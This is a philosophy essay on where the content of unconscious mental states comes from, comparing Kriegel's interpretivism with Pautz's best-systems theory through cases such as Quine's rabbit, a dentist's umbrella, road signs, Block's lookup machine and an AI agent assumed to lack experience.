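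The example comes from W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since the two always appear together. Pointing doesn't help the linguist, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one.

The way the farmer counts doesn't settle whether his beliefs are about rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. He would say that there is one rabbit under the barn, whereas one rabbit has many parts. But an interpreter who thinks his beliefs are about rabbit parts can also reinterpret his use of "one". Perhaps he says "one rabbit" when all the rabbit parts belong to the same animal, in which case he would count exactly as he does now. Adjustments like this can protect the rabbit-part interpretation from anything he might say.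 His behaviour doesn't rule it out either, since he would block the same hole with the same plank whichever belief he had. And any state of his that tracks rabbits also tracks their undetached parts.

### One umbrella, two explanations

The two interpretations of the farmer agree about what is under the barn and differ only in how they divide it up. Interpretations can also differ about what a person believes the world is like, if they compensate by attributing different desires to her.

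A dentist takes an umbrella on her way out while thinking about a phone call. Presumably she thinks it will rain, but, as with the baker's flour, that inference depends on what she wants. Decision theorists measure the strength of a belief as a probability and the strength of a desire as a number called a *utility*. To find the expected utility of an action, they multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. A rational person chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

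| | Probability of rain | Take it, rain | Take it, dry | Leave it, rain | Leave it, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation A | 0.8 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Interpretation B | 0.2 | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

On interpretation A, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of (0.8 × 5) + (0.2 × 2) = 4.4, and leaving it has one of (0.8 × 0) + (0.2 × 6) = 1.2. On interpretation B, taking it has an expected utility of (0.2 × 20) + (0.8 × 0.5) = 4.4, and leaving it has one of (0.2 × 0) + (0.8 × 1.5) = 1.2. Both interpretations predict that she will take the umbrella, although on A she thinks rain is likely and on B she thinks it is unlikely.

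The totals match because they depend only on the products of probability and utility. Rain is a quarter as probable on B as on A, so the utilities in rain are four times as large. A dry day is four times as probable, so the utilities on a dry day are a quarter as large. The same method would produce a matching interpretation for any probability of rain between 0 and 1.

Offering her a bet would not separate the interpretations. Suppose that on A a pound is worth 1 to her in any weather. On B, it is then worth 4 in rain and 0.25 on a dry day. On both, she would rather have a pound if it rains than a pound if it stays dry. New evidence doesn't separate them either. Suppose she hears a forecast that is twice as likely on a dry day as on a rainy one. On A, her probability of rain falls to 2/3, and the expected utilities become 4 for taking the umbrella and 2 for leaving it. On B, her probability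 falls to 1/9, and the expected utilities become about 2.7 and 1.3. On both interpretations, taking the umbrella still has twice the expected utility of leaving it.

On B, the dentist has a strange preference. She values a sheltered walk in the rain more than thirteen times as much as a dry walk without an umbrella, whereas on A she slightly prefers the dry walk. But none of her choices rules out the strange preference.

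### What the interpreter's experience can settle

Kriegel holds that the ideal interpreter's conscious thought gets definite content from its felt character. Graham, Horgan and Tienson make a similar claim about ordinary thinkers in a passage that Pautz quotes. They say that thinking "Lo, a rabbit" feels different from thinking "Lo, a collection of undetached rabbit parts". If they are right, and the same is true of the interpreter, then when the interpreter thinks that the farmer believes there is a rabbit under the barn, its thought is definitely about a belief concerning rabbits, not rabbit parts.

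But an interpreter who thinks that the farmer believes in rabbit parts also has a thought with its own felt character, and so with a definite content. A jury can likewise return a clear verdict even if the evidence supports the opposite verdict just as well. The interpreter's experience helps explain why its thought has a determinate content, but not whether the facts about the farmer single out one thought for the interpreter to have.

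This is awkward for Kriegel, because the main reason for starting from experience was that tracking and function seemed not to determine content. An interpreter choosing between rabbits and rabbit parts must rely largely on facts about what the farmer tracks and does. If those facts did not determine the content before the interpreter was introduced, they cannot determine it for the interpreter, and having a *conscious* thought about them provides no further evidence. On Kriegel's most explicit formula, if both interpreters are possible, the farmer has both beliefs, and the dentist thinks both that rain is likely and that it is unlikely.

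Kriegel expects ties between interpretations to be very rare. But Quine's method produces a rival for almost any belief about a thing with parts, and the dentist's numbers can be adjusted to suit almost any degree of confidence. Ties will be rare only if something excludes nearly all of these rivals.

The farmer's own conscious thoughts might rule out the rival interpretation. Kriegel's interpreter knows much more about him than Quine's linguist knows about the speakers, including what he was consciously thinking when he saw the rabbit run under the barn. If that thought was definitely about a rabbit, it would be perverse to suppose that he then formed a lasting belief about rabbit parts. This is a good answer in the farmer's case, at least if conscious thoughts get their contents from how they feel. But it relies on the farmer's experience, rather than the interpreter's, to rule out the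 rival.

The answer also doesn't cover every case. The early visual state that turns a woman's wrist towards a mug never gives rise to a conscious thought about what it represents, so no such thought can show whether that is the handle or the handle's undetached parts. And the dentist may never have consciously considered how likely rain was that morning, or how much she would enjoy walking in it.

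### Living with indeterminacy

Kriegel could accept that the contents of unconscious states are often indeterminate and claim determinacy only for conscious ones. Pautz (2021) gives some support for treating them differently. In *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, he argues that it makes no sense to suppose there is no fact about whether someone is having a reddish or a blackish experience. But he thinks some thoughts have indeterminate contents. The thought that democracy is in trouble is much less precise than the thought that 68 plus 57 equals 125, and he wants a theory of content to explain both the imprecision and the precision.

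Accepting indeterminacy makes little practical difference in the farmer's case. If there is no fact about whether his belief is about a rabbit or rabbit parts while he mends his tractor, that will not lead anyone to mispredict where he will put the plank.

Indeterminacy is harder to accept in the dentist's case. Suppose she takes her umbrella out under a clear blue sky. On interpretation A she has misjudged the weather, and on B she has judged it correctly but has unusual tastes. We would normally think that one of these is true of her and that a friend could be mistaken about which. If her belief is indeterminate between them, there is no fact about whether she has made a mistake. Accepting this would also bring Kriegel close to a view that Horgan and Graham rejected, that unconscious states have no determinate content.

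A more moderate proposal is to count only what *all* ideal interpreters would ascribe. All the interpreters of the farmer agree that he believes something that is true just when there is a rabbit under the barn. This agreement is enough for philosophers who identify a belief's content with the set of possible situations in which it would be true, because on their view a belief in the rabbit and a belief in its undetached parts have the same content. But someone who thinks that a belief about the evening star differs from one about the morning star needs finer-grained contents, and the need for such contents was one of the reasons for bringing in experience.

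The interpreters all agree that the dentist would rather have the umbrella if it rains and would rather not have it if it stays dry, because multiplying two utilities by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger. They also agree that she isn't certain whether it will rain. But for every probability strictly between 0 and 1, some interpretation that gives rain that probability fits her choices, so they agree on nothing else about how likely she thinks rain is. On this proposal, she believes neither that it will probably rain nor that it probably won't.

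### Charity, reasonable beliefs and natural properties

Kriegel could require the interpreter to reject some of these rivals instead of accepting them all. Davidson's principle of charity, which Kriegel already uses, gives no reason to prefer rabbits to rabbit parts, because the farmer is equally right on both interpretations. But it favors interpretation A of the dentist if it rains on four out of five mornings that look like this one, because she is then better informed on A than on B.

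However, an interpretation that makes the dentist's belief true can still be wrong. Suppose she has seen the sky only through a newly tinted window that makes a clear morning look stormy, and rain is in fact very unlikely. An interpreter who wants her to be right should prefer B, on which she thinks rain is unlikely. But surely the dark-looking sky has misled her, and A is correct.

David Lewis's theory can explain why. One requirement is that the best interpretation of a person should tend to make her behaviour rational, but A and B meet it equally well. Lewis therefore adds a *humanity principle*, which Pautz divides into two parts. People tend to have basic beliefs and desires that are reasonable in themselves, and beliefs that are reasonable given their experiences and evidence. The dentist's view of the sky makes it reasonable for her to expect rain, even though it won't rain. If most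 people have little reason to value a wet walk thirteen times as much as a dry one, that also counts against B.

The principle still allows for eccentric people. If the dentist felt a thrill of pleasure whenever she was out in the rain, that experience, again her own, would give the interpreter evidence for B's utilities. The interpreter would then have to weigh it against the evidence of the dark sky.

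Lewis also had an answer for cases like the farmer's. He thought that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that the things that have them really resemble one another. Something is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not. Lewis held that the best interpretation tends to give people thoughts about more natural properties. On this view, the farmer's belief is about a rabbit because rabbits resemble one another in anatomy, ancestry and behaviour, whereas an ear, a liver and a hair have little in common except that they belong to a rabbit.

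Other rival interpretations are harder to dismiss by appeal to naturalness. Quine also considered brief stages in the life of a rabbit, and these resemble one another about as closely as rabbits do. Naturalness doesn't favor either interpretation of the dentist, because both are about rain, and a probability of 0.8 is no more natural than one of 0.2.

The two answers may still come from a single principle. According to Pautz, Lewis derived the preference for natural properties from the humanity principle. Given the emeralds people have seen, it is more reasonable to believe that all emeralds are green than that they are all grue, and an interpreter should ascribe the more reasonable belief. Likewise, what the farmer saw gives him better reason to believe there is a rabbit than to believe anything more contrived. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, instead reads Lewis as holding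 that the correct interpretation of a person's total theory is roughly the admissible one that comes closest to making that theory true. This would again favour B for the dentist with the tinted window, unless something else made B inadmissible. Pautz's reading therefore deals better with people whose evidence misleads them.

Horgan and Graham object that it would be a brute fact if naturalness helped settle what people think about. Pautz replies that everyone already accepts that some properties are more natural than others. He thinks it is Horgan and Graham who need an extra brute fact, a law linking a certain brain state to a special experience of thinking about rabbits and not about their parts. The reply is fair, but Horgan and Graham could accept that rabbits form a more natural kind and still ask why that should matter to what the farmer believes. Deriving naturalness from reasonable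 belief helps answer this, because it is less surprising that what people have reason to believe affects what they believe.

Kriegel could adopt all of Lewis's principles, since a perfectly rational interpreter would presumably respect them. The interpreter would then ascribe a belief about a rabbit to the farmer and an expectation of rain to the dentist. But it would have no choice left to make, and would be as dispensable as it seemed in the potter's case.

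### Pautz's theory

Lewis's humanity principle ties the dentist's beliefs to her evidence, so we need to know what determines her evidence. Pautz calls this the *problem of evidence*, and his own theory begins from it. Lewis wrote as if a person's evidence were part of the physical facts about her. Pautz replies that her evidence depends on what her experiences are like, which he thinks depends on what they represent. The dark sky gives the dentist a reason to expect rain because she has an experience that represents a dark sky. Lewis therefore needs an account of what experiences represent before he can give an account of what people believe.

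Lewis briefly suggested a causal account, on which a state that round things typically cause is a good candidate for the visual experience of something round. Pautz objects that beliefs and unconscious states also respond to round things, and that it is hard to determine on a causal account which of a state's many causes it represents. He describes a planet where every black object has a red object sealed inside it, every white object has a green one, and a natural process maintains these pairings. When someone there looks at a black object, his visual state tracks both the black surface and the red interior, just as the farmer's state tracks both rabbits and their parts. If tracking fixed what the experience was like, there might be no fact about whether it was blackish or reddish, a kind of indeterminacy that Pautz considers incoherent.

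A defender of tracking could answer that the tracking relation that matters is one that holds only to the surface. Pautz considers this arbitrary. A very similar relation holds to the red interior, and he finds it hard to believe that such a small difference could decide which colour a person experiences.

Pautz concludes that sensory experience must be a starting point. On his view, someone who sees a tomato stands in an irreducible relation, the *conscious-of relation*, to a certain colour and shape. The brain determines which colours and shapes a person is conscious of, but the relation is not a physical one such as tracking. Pautz thinks the contents of these experiences are thin. They include colours, shapes, movements, sounds and bodily feelings, but not being a rabbit or being about to rain. This part of the theory does not require thinking to have a felt character of its own, and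 Pautz doubts that it has one.

Pautz explains belief and desire with a view he called *phenomenal functionalism* in 2013 and developed into the *best systems theory* in 2021. On this view, a person has a certain belief if all the best interpretations of her, given her history of experiences and her resulting dispositions to act, assign her that belief. The best interpretations make her as rational as possible overall, partly by assigning her beliefs and desires that her experiences give her reason to have, and partly by making her actions sensible in light of those beliefs and desires.

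Pautz's example is Karl, a human ancestor with no language, who sees a rock flying at his head and moves aside. On a perverse interpretation, Karl believes that the rock is moving away, wants it to hit him, and thinks that stepping aside will magically bring it back. Like interpretation B, this explains his action by changing both his beliefs and his desires. But Karl's experience of a rock coming towards him gives him a reason to believe that one is, and he has no reason to want it to hit him. The ordinary interpretation makes him much more rational, so it is correct.

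The best interpretation need not make a person completely rational. If Karl were mentally ill and regularly acted against the evidence of his senses, the best interpretations would give him some unreasonable beliefs. The theory is harder to apply when a person could be unreasonable in more than one way. Suppose the dentist takes her umbrella on a hundred clear mornings in a row. Either she keeps expecting rain without any reason, or she places an extraordinary value on having an umbrella if it does rain. In 2013 Pautz admitted that the notion of a best interpretation was still nebulous. His later theory requires an optimal balance between rationality in belief and rationality in desire, but it offers no general way to weigh an unreasonable belief against an unreasonable desire. If the two are equally bad, the best interpretations differ, and it is indeterminate whether she expects rain.

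Pautz concedes that his theory also relies on many facts about what a person has reason to believe, and he doesn't try to explain these facts in other terms. He can't define actions as movements caused by beliefs and desires, because he uses actions to explain beliefs and desires. Instead, he says Karl's actions are the things Karl experiences himself as making happen.

According to Pautz, thought without language is limited because a person's experiences give her reasons for beliefs about only some things. Karl keeps taking three shells from a pile and stringing them into necklaces. He can see that there are three, so on all the best interpretations he believes that there are three. Now suppose that some unconscious mechanism makes him wave his arms whenever there are exactly 167 shells in front of him. He might believe that there are 167 shells and want to wave his arms at 167, or he might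 mistakenly believe that there are 168 and want to wave them at 168. Again, different combinations of belief and desire fit the same behavior, but here his experience can't settle which is right, because a pile of 167 shells looks the same to him as a pile of 168. Pautz concludes that Karl has neither belief.

The same limit applies to the umbrella. The dark sky gives the dentist a reason to think that rain is likely, so the theory favours A over B. But no sky looks like an 80 per cent chance of rain rather than a 79 per cent chance, so the theory does not give her the exact probability in the table. Pautz thinks that people can have more precise beliefs through language. Someone who understands and accepts a sentence believes what it means in her community. Its meaning depends mostly on how people use it, with a preference for simple and natural rules. If the dentist reads that there is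 an 80 per cent chance of rain and accepts it, she can believe exactly that.

The farmer's rabbit is an easier case, since Pautz thinks people can have beliefs about familiar kinds without language. In his 2013 chapter, Pautz says that a man looking at a rabbit has the sensory experience of focusing on the whole animal and not just on a part of it. The man would also insist that his beliefs are about rabbits and not about undetached rabbit parts. A follower of Quine could reinterpret what the man says, as before, but could not reinterpret his experience in the same way, since Pautz holds that its content is fixed before any interpretation begins. However, that content is thin. It includes a furry outline that moves as a unit, and getting from there to a belief about a *rabbit* depends on its being more reasonable to form beliefs about natural kinds.

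### The interpreter's experience and the subject's

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Kriegel with Pautz because both explain non-phenomenal content by ideal rational interpretation. Kriegel locates the experience that gives the farmer's belief its content in the mind of a possible interpreter, while Pautz locates it in the mind of the farmer, who saw the rabbit run under the barn. According to Pautz, the dentist expects rain because this is the reasonable response to how the sky looked to *her*. On his view, the potter, who has no experiences, would have no determinate beliefs.

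Kriegel's interpreter can take the same experiences into account, so the two theories may well give the same answers about the farmer and the dentist. In both cases, though, the subject's experience helps to exclude the rival interpretation, so determinacy is a better reason to accept Pautz's theory than Kriegel's. According to Pautz, Kriegel said he would take a view like Pautz's about conscious thoughts if he came to doubt that their felt character fixes their contents.

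Pautz's main objection to Kriegel concerns what he calls killer believers, who have beliefs like ours but give off rays that destroy any interpreter about to discover those beliefs. Their beliefs would therefore never produce the right thought in an interpreter, so on Kriegel's account those beliefs would seem to have no content. Pautz avoids the problem because the best interpretation of the killer believers doesn't depend on anyone surviving to think of it. Kriegel could use the weaker reading he needed for the potter, on which the interpreter only has to consider a complete description of the killer believers.

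Kriegel's theory covers one kind of case that Pautz's does not. Pautz assigns beliefs and desires to a whole person, not to particular states inside her. He defends this with an example. Suppose Karl is happily eating ice cream, and for ten seconds the neural symbols that usually go with finding something delicious swap with those that go with finding it disgusting. Nothing changes in his experience or behaviour. A theory that gives each symbol a fixed content implies that for ten seconds Karl believes the ice cream is disgusting, and Pautz thinks this is plainly false.

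But vision scientists want to know what one state represents when a woman's wrist turns towards a mug. That state is not one of her beliefs or desires, and she has no reasons for being in it, so Pautz's theory gives it no content. Kriegel's interpreter could take it to represent that the handle leans to the left. To rule out the content that the handle's undetached parts lean to the left, the interpreter would have to rely on something like Lewis's preference for natural properties, because neither the woman's experience nor the interpreter's own would decide between the two.

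## A road sign, tree rings and a lookup table: does the account separate minds from signs?

Kriegel's interpretivism can cover a single stage of visual processing, and he also applies it to words and pictures, so the same rule should give the content of a road sign. Suppose a sign with a leaping deer stands where a road enters a wood. A nurse who drives that way every day believes that deer may cross there, though this morning she is thinking about her shift instead. The sign and her belief have roughly the same content, and neither has any felt character, so Kriegel's rule applies to both. But the nurse believes something and the sign doesn't, and Kriegel needs to explain the difference.

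### The sign and the people who use it

Almost all the interpreter's evidence about the sign concerns people. It knows what an official was consciously thinking when she chose the design, and that drivers who see the sign slow down and look into the trees. It learns much less from the painted metal, since the same picture over a butcher's door would probably mean that he sells venison.

Even when nobody is on the road, the sign means that deer may cross, and a driver who thinks it advertises a zoo has misread it. So the content belongs to the sign and not just to whoever reads it. But the sign has this content only because of how people use signs of that kind. If the government announced that the leaping deer would mark picnic sites from January, and drivers accepted the change, the sign would have a new meaning although nobody had touched it. An announcement could change the nurse's belief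 only by persuading her. The evidence about her belief is mostly about her. She brakes at the edge of the wood, is uneasy there at dusk, and would do the same if someone stole the sign.

On Grice's 1957 account, a person means something by a signal, roughly, if she intends an audience to believe it, partly because they recognise this intention. The signal has a standard meaning because people regularly use it with such intentions. In Kriegel's illustration, the word "cat" represents cats only because it is related to thoughts about cats, whereas the thoughts represent cats without needing such a relation. He notes that philosophers have extended the approach from language to pictures. On this approach, a damp stain that happens to look like a bishop is not a picture of one, because nobody intended anything by it. An ideal interpreter would probably agree, since it would know that a leaking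 pipe caused the stain and would attribute content about a bishop only to the experiences of people looking at the wall.

Grice and Kriegel will therefore agree about most signs. But Grice's account takes the contents of intentions for granted, and many intentions are themselves non-phenomenal. The official may have been thinking about something else when she ordered the deer signs. Her intention to warn drivers was then a standing state. Someone who starts from experience must explain the content of that intention before using it to explain the content of the signs.

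### One rule or two

One reason to want separate rules is that signs, unlike beliefs, are conventional. People need to agree on what a sign means because signs are for communicating, and they can agree to change it. The nurse's belief isn't a message to anyone. Grice's account also preserves a natural order of explanation, in which people first have thoughts and then find marks to express them. Kriegel's rule puts the official's standing intention and the sign on the same level, since both depend on an interpreter. He can say that the interpreter uses the intention to interpret the sign, but the interpreter will also use what the official wrote to work out what she intended.

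In his overview, Kriegel calls interpretivism a "unified" account but doesn't argue that this makes it better. He may think it does because his main division is between underived and derived content, which puts the nurse's belief and the sign together. A philosopher who used Grice's account for signs and Searle's for beliefs would need a third rule for early vision, or would have to deny that the visual state that turns a woman's wrist has content. Grice's account doesn't cover that state, since nobody intends anything by it, and Searle's doesn't either.

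Other philosophers have wanted one rule for reasons unrelated to experience. Ruth Millikan, who explains content by tracking, argues that words have the same tracking property that gives mental states their content. Kriegel also points out that philosophers who start from tracking and those who start from experience could, in principle, give the same account of how content passes from its source to other things. He could therefore have adopted Grice's account of signs without changing what he says about experience.

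The announcement about picnic sites does not show that he should have. It shows that different facts settle the content of a sign and of a belief, but an interpreter can follow the same rule while taking different facts into account. Kriegel's formula also allows the interpreter to ascribe different kinds of thing. The best interpretation of the nurse ascribes to her a belief that deer may cross, whereas the best interpretation of the sign ascribes only a meaning. But then the interpreter needs grounds for treating the two differently.

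### Tree rings and a thermostat

Near the sign is the stump of a pine with 140 rings. Kriegel writes that a tree's rings can represent its age "to a botanist". The botanist needs a separate representation of the rings, which comes from looking at them and counting, just as a neuroscientist needs a separate representation of the visual state that represents a circle to them. Conscious states don't need a separate representation, so the remark distinguishes them from everything else, but it doesn't distinguish unconscious mental states from tree rings.

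An ideal interpreter would know that the pine usually added one ring a year, and could work out its age from the rings without taking them to be *about* its age. Suppose the pine added no ring in a year of severe drought and was 141 years old. The botanist counts 140 rings and gets the age wrong. The mistake seems to be hers, and it would be odd to say that the stump had made one too. Grice drew a similar distinction. Spots mean measles only if the patient has measles, but a bus conductor who rings the bell to signal that the bus is full can be wrong about that. The tree rings are like the spots. The interpreter has no reason to ascribe to them a content that could be false, so only the botanist is claiming that the tree is 140 years old.

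She could turn a slice of the stump into a sign by mounting it in a museum and pinning dates to the rings. The slice would then record the tree's history, and a pin in the wrong place would make the record wrong. The evidence for this content would again be how she and her visitors use the slice.

Kriegel's wording may suggest that the botanist explains only why the rings represent the pine's age *to* someone, in which case perhaps they already represented it before she arrived. On his own account, this could be true only if an ideal interpreter would ascribe that content to them. It seems more likely that he is using "represent" loosely, as people do when they say that smoke means fire.

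A thermostat is a harder case than the stump because it acts on the information it carries. In the nurse's hall, a metal strip bends as it cools, and at 19 degrees it closes a circuit that starts the boiler. We might say that the thermostat believes the hall is cold and wants it to be warmer. Now suppose her son holds an ice cube against the strip, and the boiler starts although the hall is warm. The thermostat is mistaken if it believes that the *hall* is cold, but right if it believes that the *strip* is cold. Nothing else it does favours either interpretation, because it only ever closes the circuit.

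The interpreter could say that the thermostat is supposed to respond to the temperature of the hall, but only on the evidence of what the manufacturer designed it to do and why the nurse bought it. The number 19 on the dial means 19 degrees for similar reasons. The dial therefore has content in the same way as the deer sign, and the interpreter has no good reason to ascribe any beliefs to the thermostat.

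### Whether the account is too generous

A critic may doubt that Kriegel can draw this conclusion. Anyone who treats a thermostat as wanting a warm hall can predict exactly when the boiler will start. If successful prediction is enough for content, thermostats, mousetraps and self-closing doors all have beliefs and desires.

Kriegel can reply that the best interpretation of a thermostat ascribes no beliefs to it because they would add nothing to the explanation of what it does. As Vitasovic describes his view, the interpreter ascribes contents by inference to the best explanation, and the bending strip and the circuit already explain why the boiler starts. But this reply can't rest on prediction alone. An ideal interpreter who knew the state of every neuron in the nurse's brain might predict that she would brake without mentioning deer. If that made it unnecessary to ascribe the belief to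 her, then by the same reasoning she would have no beliefs either.

The interpreter's gain must therefore be a better explanation. The nurse's belief that deer may cross explains why she brakes, why she is uneasy at dusk and why she warns her son when he borrows the car. It would explain these even if her neurons had been arranged rather differently. A general description is useful for thermostats too, since some contain metal strips and others electronic sensors. But "it starts the boiler when the temperature falls" already covers both, and attributing a belief to the thermostat doesn't improve that description.

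A second reply is that the two cases differ because a belief needs a system of connected states. The nurse brakes because she believes that deer may cross, believes that her brakes work and wants to avoid an accident. If she were a photographer looking for deer, the same belief might lead her to park and wait. The thermostat has no other states that could combine with its response to cold to change what it does. Road signs form a system of a kind, since drivers learn more from a deer sign and a speed limit together than from either alone, but it is the drivers who combine them, and the signs have no effect on each other.

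An engineer could give the thermostat a clock, a window sensor and a record of when the family usually comes home. There is probably no exact number of additions after which the best interpretation would include beliefs. This need not worry Kriegel, since it is equally hard to say at what age a baby first believes something. The reply also allows the early visual state to have content without being a belief, because it is connected to other stages of processing but plays no part in the woman's reasoning.

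### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block described a machine that behaves like a thinker although almost nothing happens inside it. A person types messages to it for an hour. A huge team of programmers has already listed every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which the machine's replies make sense. When the person types sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. To make the replies convincing, the programmers imagine how a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would answer.

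Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", however clever its conversation. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other, and so makes brilliant moves that he didn't think of himself.

Nobody could build the machine with ordinary materials. Block supposes that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. The list would contain (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, which is more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. He adds that physics doesn't rule out infinitely divisible matter, which could store the whole list in the space of a human head. Kriegel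 claims that his principle holds however the actual world turns out to be, so if the world could turn out to contain such a machine, he can't dismiss the case as impossible.

Suppose the machine prints that "Bertha's" sister lives by the sea. Later, when the person asks about Christmas, it prints that Bertha will spend it on the coast. The person will naturally conclude that the machine believes the sister lives by the sea, and this will help him predict its other replies. So the first reply to the critic, that ascribing beliefs gains us nothing, fails for someone who sees only the conversation.

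An ideal interpreter also knows about the list, and knows that a programmer thought of both sentences and chose the second to fit the first. It can therefore ascribe contents to the printed sentences on the same kind of evidence it used for the deer sign. The sentences have those contents because of the people who write and read them. The machine is more like an enormous phrase book with a fast index, and the interpreter can explain the whole conversation without ascribing any belief to it.

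But this explanation relies on the programmers, and Block points out that the same machine could come into existence by a cosmic accident. It would be no more intelligent, but there would be nobody else whose intelligence could explain its replies. The requirement of a system of connected states handles this case better. If the machine believed that the sister lived by the sea, we would expect one lasting state to help produce its replies about Christmas, train fares and swimming across many conversations. But its replies come from separate entries, so changing one entry to say that the sister lived in the mountains would change what the machine printed in only that conversation.

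This reply works only if the connections have to be inside the machine. If the machine's answers only have to fit together, it meets the requirement, because the programmers made sure that they would. So it matters which of Kriegel's descriptions of the ideal interpreter we use. An interpreter who knows every relevant fact knows how the machine works. But an interpreter who simply applies Dennett's method perfectly is trying to predict behaviour, and ascribing beliefs to the machine does that very well.

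To exclude the machine, Dennett suggested that a system would count as intelligent only if it could converse sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work required. Block replies that this concedes his point, because it is a condition on how the system works inside. He also asks whether the system must avoid the explosion altogether or only postpone it for long enough, since human beings might fail the first requirement and some version of his machine might meet the second.

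Kriegel can make the concession more easily than a behaviourist can. His interpreter already considers the nurse's experiences and her neurons as well as her driving, so it has no reason to ignore the machine's list. He also doesn't have to require that every believer work as humans do. Block himself imagines Martians who behave like us but process information very differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinistic to deny that they are intelligent. Block says only that intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, and admits he can't say exactly what that is.

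Another of Block's examples poses a harder problem for the requirement of connected states. A robot contains a complete description of the nurse's psychology and uses it to work out what she would do. Its internal states might affect one another in much the same pattern as her beliefs and desires, so an interpreter looking for connected states would probably ascribe beliefs to it. Block thinks the robot arguably has no thoughts, because it manipulates *descriptions* of her thinking, but he acknowledges that his argument is incomplete.

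### Which states are mental

Horgan and Kriegel, in *Phenomenal Intentionality Meets the Extended Mind* (2008), suggest separating minds from signs by a mark of the mental, a feature that makes a state mental. In Kriegel's later summary, the concept of mind is like the concept of a bird, which has typical examples, such as robins, and less typical ones, such as penguins. All typical mental states have phenomenal intentionality, and other states are mental to the extent that they are appropriately related to the typical ones. The nurse's belief about deer is mental because it is closely connected with her conscious life. For instance, it affects what she feels at dusk and what she thinks when something moves between the trees.

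This is an answer to the complaint that Kriegel finds too many minds, but it does not reduce the number of things that have content. The deer sign still has content, though not mental content.

The 2008 paper uses the proposal to accommodate the *extended mind* hypothesis, according to which parts of a person's mind can be outside his body. In Andy Clark and David Chalmers's example, Otto has a failing memory and writes the address of a museum in a notebook he always carries. Grice can explain the meaning of this written sentence by what Otto intended when he wrote it, but Clark and Chalmers say the entry is also one of Otto's beliefs. If they are right, a philosopher with separate rules for signs and beliefs has to decide which rule gives the entry its content. Kriegel can use one rule for its content and then ask separately whether the entry is related to Otto's conscious thoughts in the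 right way to be mental.

It is hard to say what the right way is, because the deer sign also affects the nurse's conscious thoughts, at least when she notices it. We might say that a belief affects a person's thoughts without her having to perceive it, but this would exclude Otto's notebook, which he has to read. Perhaps the relation comes in degrees. Otto's entry would then be less typical of the mental than the nurse's belief but more typical than the sign, since he relies on it constantly and nobody else uses it.

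The proposal also excludes Block's machine, which has no conscious states for its stored replies to be related to. The programmers had conscious thoughts when they wrote the replies, but that doesn't make the list part of their minds, any more than a published novel is part of its author's. This reason for excluding the machine doesn't depend on how simple its processing is, so it applies equally to the potter on the planet without experience, even if her states combine just as the nurse's do. If a merely possible interpreter is enough to give the potter's states content, she would have a state that was about a key and sent her to the flowerpot, but it would not be a mental state. Kriegel could accept this result, or he could count similarity to typical mental states as one of the appropriate relations. The potter's state would then be mental to some degree, and an entry in Block's list would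 hardly be mental at all.

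## An AI system assumed to have no experience

A bookkeeper at a theatre asks an AI agent to report on March's ticket sales and says the total is in a file called "March". The agent lists the contents of the folder, and no such file appears. It prints "The March file is missing" and searches the rest of the drive, but doesn't find it there either. It had planned to copy the total from the file, but instead it opens the sales sheet for each night in March and adds up the figures.

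The agent consists of a language model and the software around it. The model is a neural network that takes a text and computes which words are likely to come next. Training sets its *weights*, the numbers that determine how strongly its units affect one another, and these normally stay the same afterwards. Its *activations* are the values of the units while it processes a particular text. When the model produces a command, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, so what the agent does next can depend on what is in the folder.

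Suppose that neither the agent nor any part of it ever has experiences, leaving aside whether this is true of real agents. The sentence on the bookkeeper's screen is still about the March file, much as a road sign is about deer, because people use those words to talk about files. It is less clear whether anything inside the agent, such as the state that made it search the drive, is about the file.

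### What the rival accounts imply

Kriegel found two claims in Searle's potentialism. The stronger claim is that every unconscious state with content could itself be conscious. The weaker claim is that only a being that could have conscious states with content can have any states with content. If the agent could never be conscious, the weaker claim alone implies that none of its states is about the file.

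An agent's lack of experience doesn't prove that it couldn't have any. A patient under deep anaesthetic has no experiences, but a potentialist would still credit her with beliefs because she will have conscious thoughts again when the drug wears off. The agent differs from her if its lack of experience follows from the kind of system it is. If a software update would make it conscious, a potentialist would have to decide whether the updated system was the same agent in the same state. If any change were allowed, even a pocket calculator would qualify as potentially conscious, just as the amoeba did on the loosest reading of "could be conscious".

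Inferentialists require links to conscious states in the same mind. The agent's state is linked to many of the agent's other states, but none of those is conscious. It is also linked to the conscious thoughts of the bookkeeper, who reads the sentence, thinks that the file is missing, and types a reply that changes what the agent does next. But if such links counted, a shopping list would be part of the mind of anyone who read it and wrote on it.

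Bourget's 2010 argument seems to leave more room for the agent's states to have content, because it allows states without experience to derive their contents from each other and, as Kriegel notes, does not require them to derive their contents from experience. However, the agent has no states with phenomenal intentionality, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bourget's account of standing beliefs traces their contents to conscious thoughts that either have phenomenal intentionality or derive their contents from states that do.

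Eliminativists who deny content to all states without experience must conclude that the agent's states have no content. Pitt and Bourget suggest that people have experiences they are unaware of, but such experiences can't give the agent's states content, because we have assumed that it has no experiences of any kind. Coleman's proposal is compatible with this assumption, since he thinks the qualities that carry content can exist without consciousness. But nothing about a language model's computations suggests that it has such qualities.

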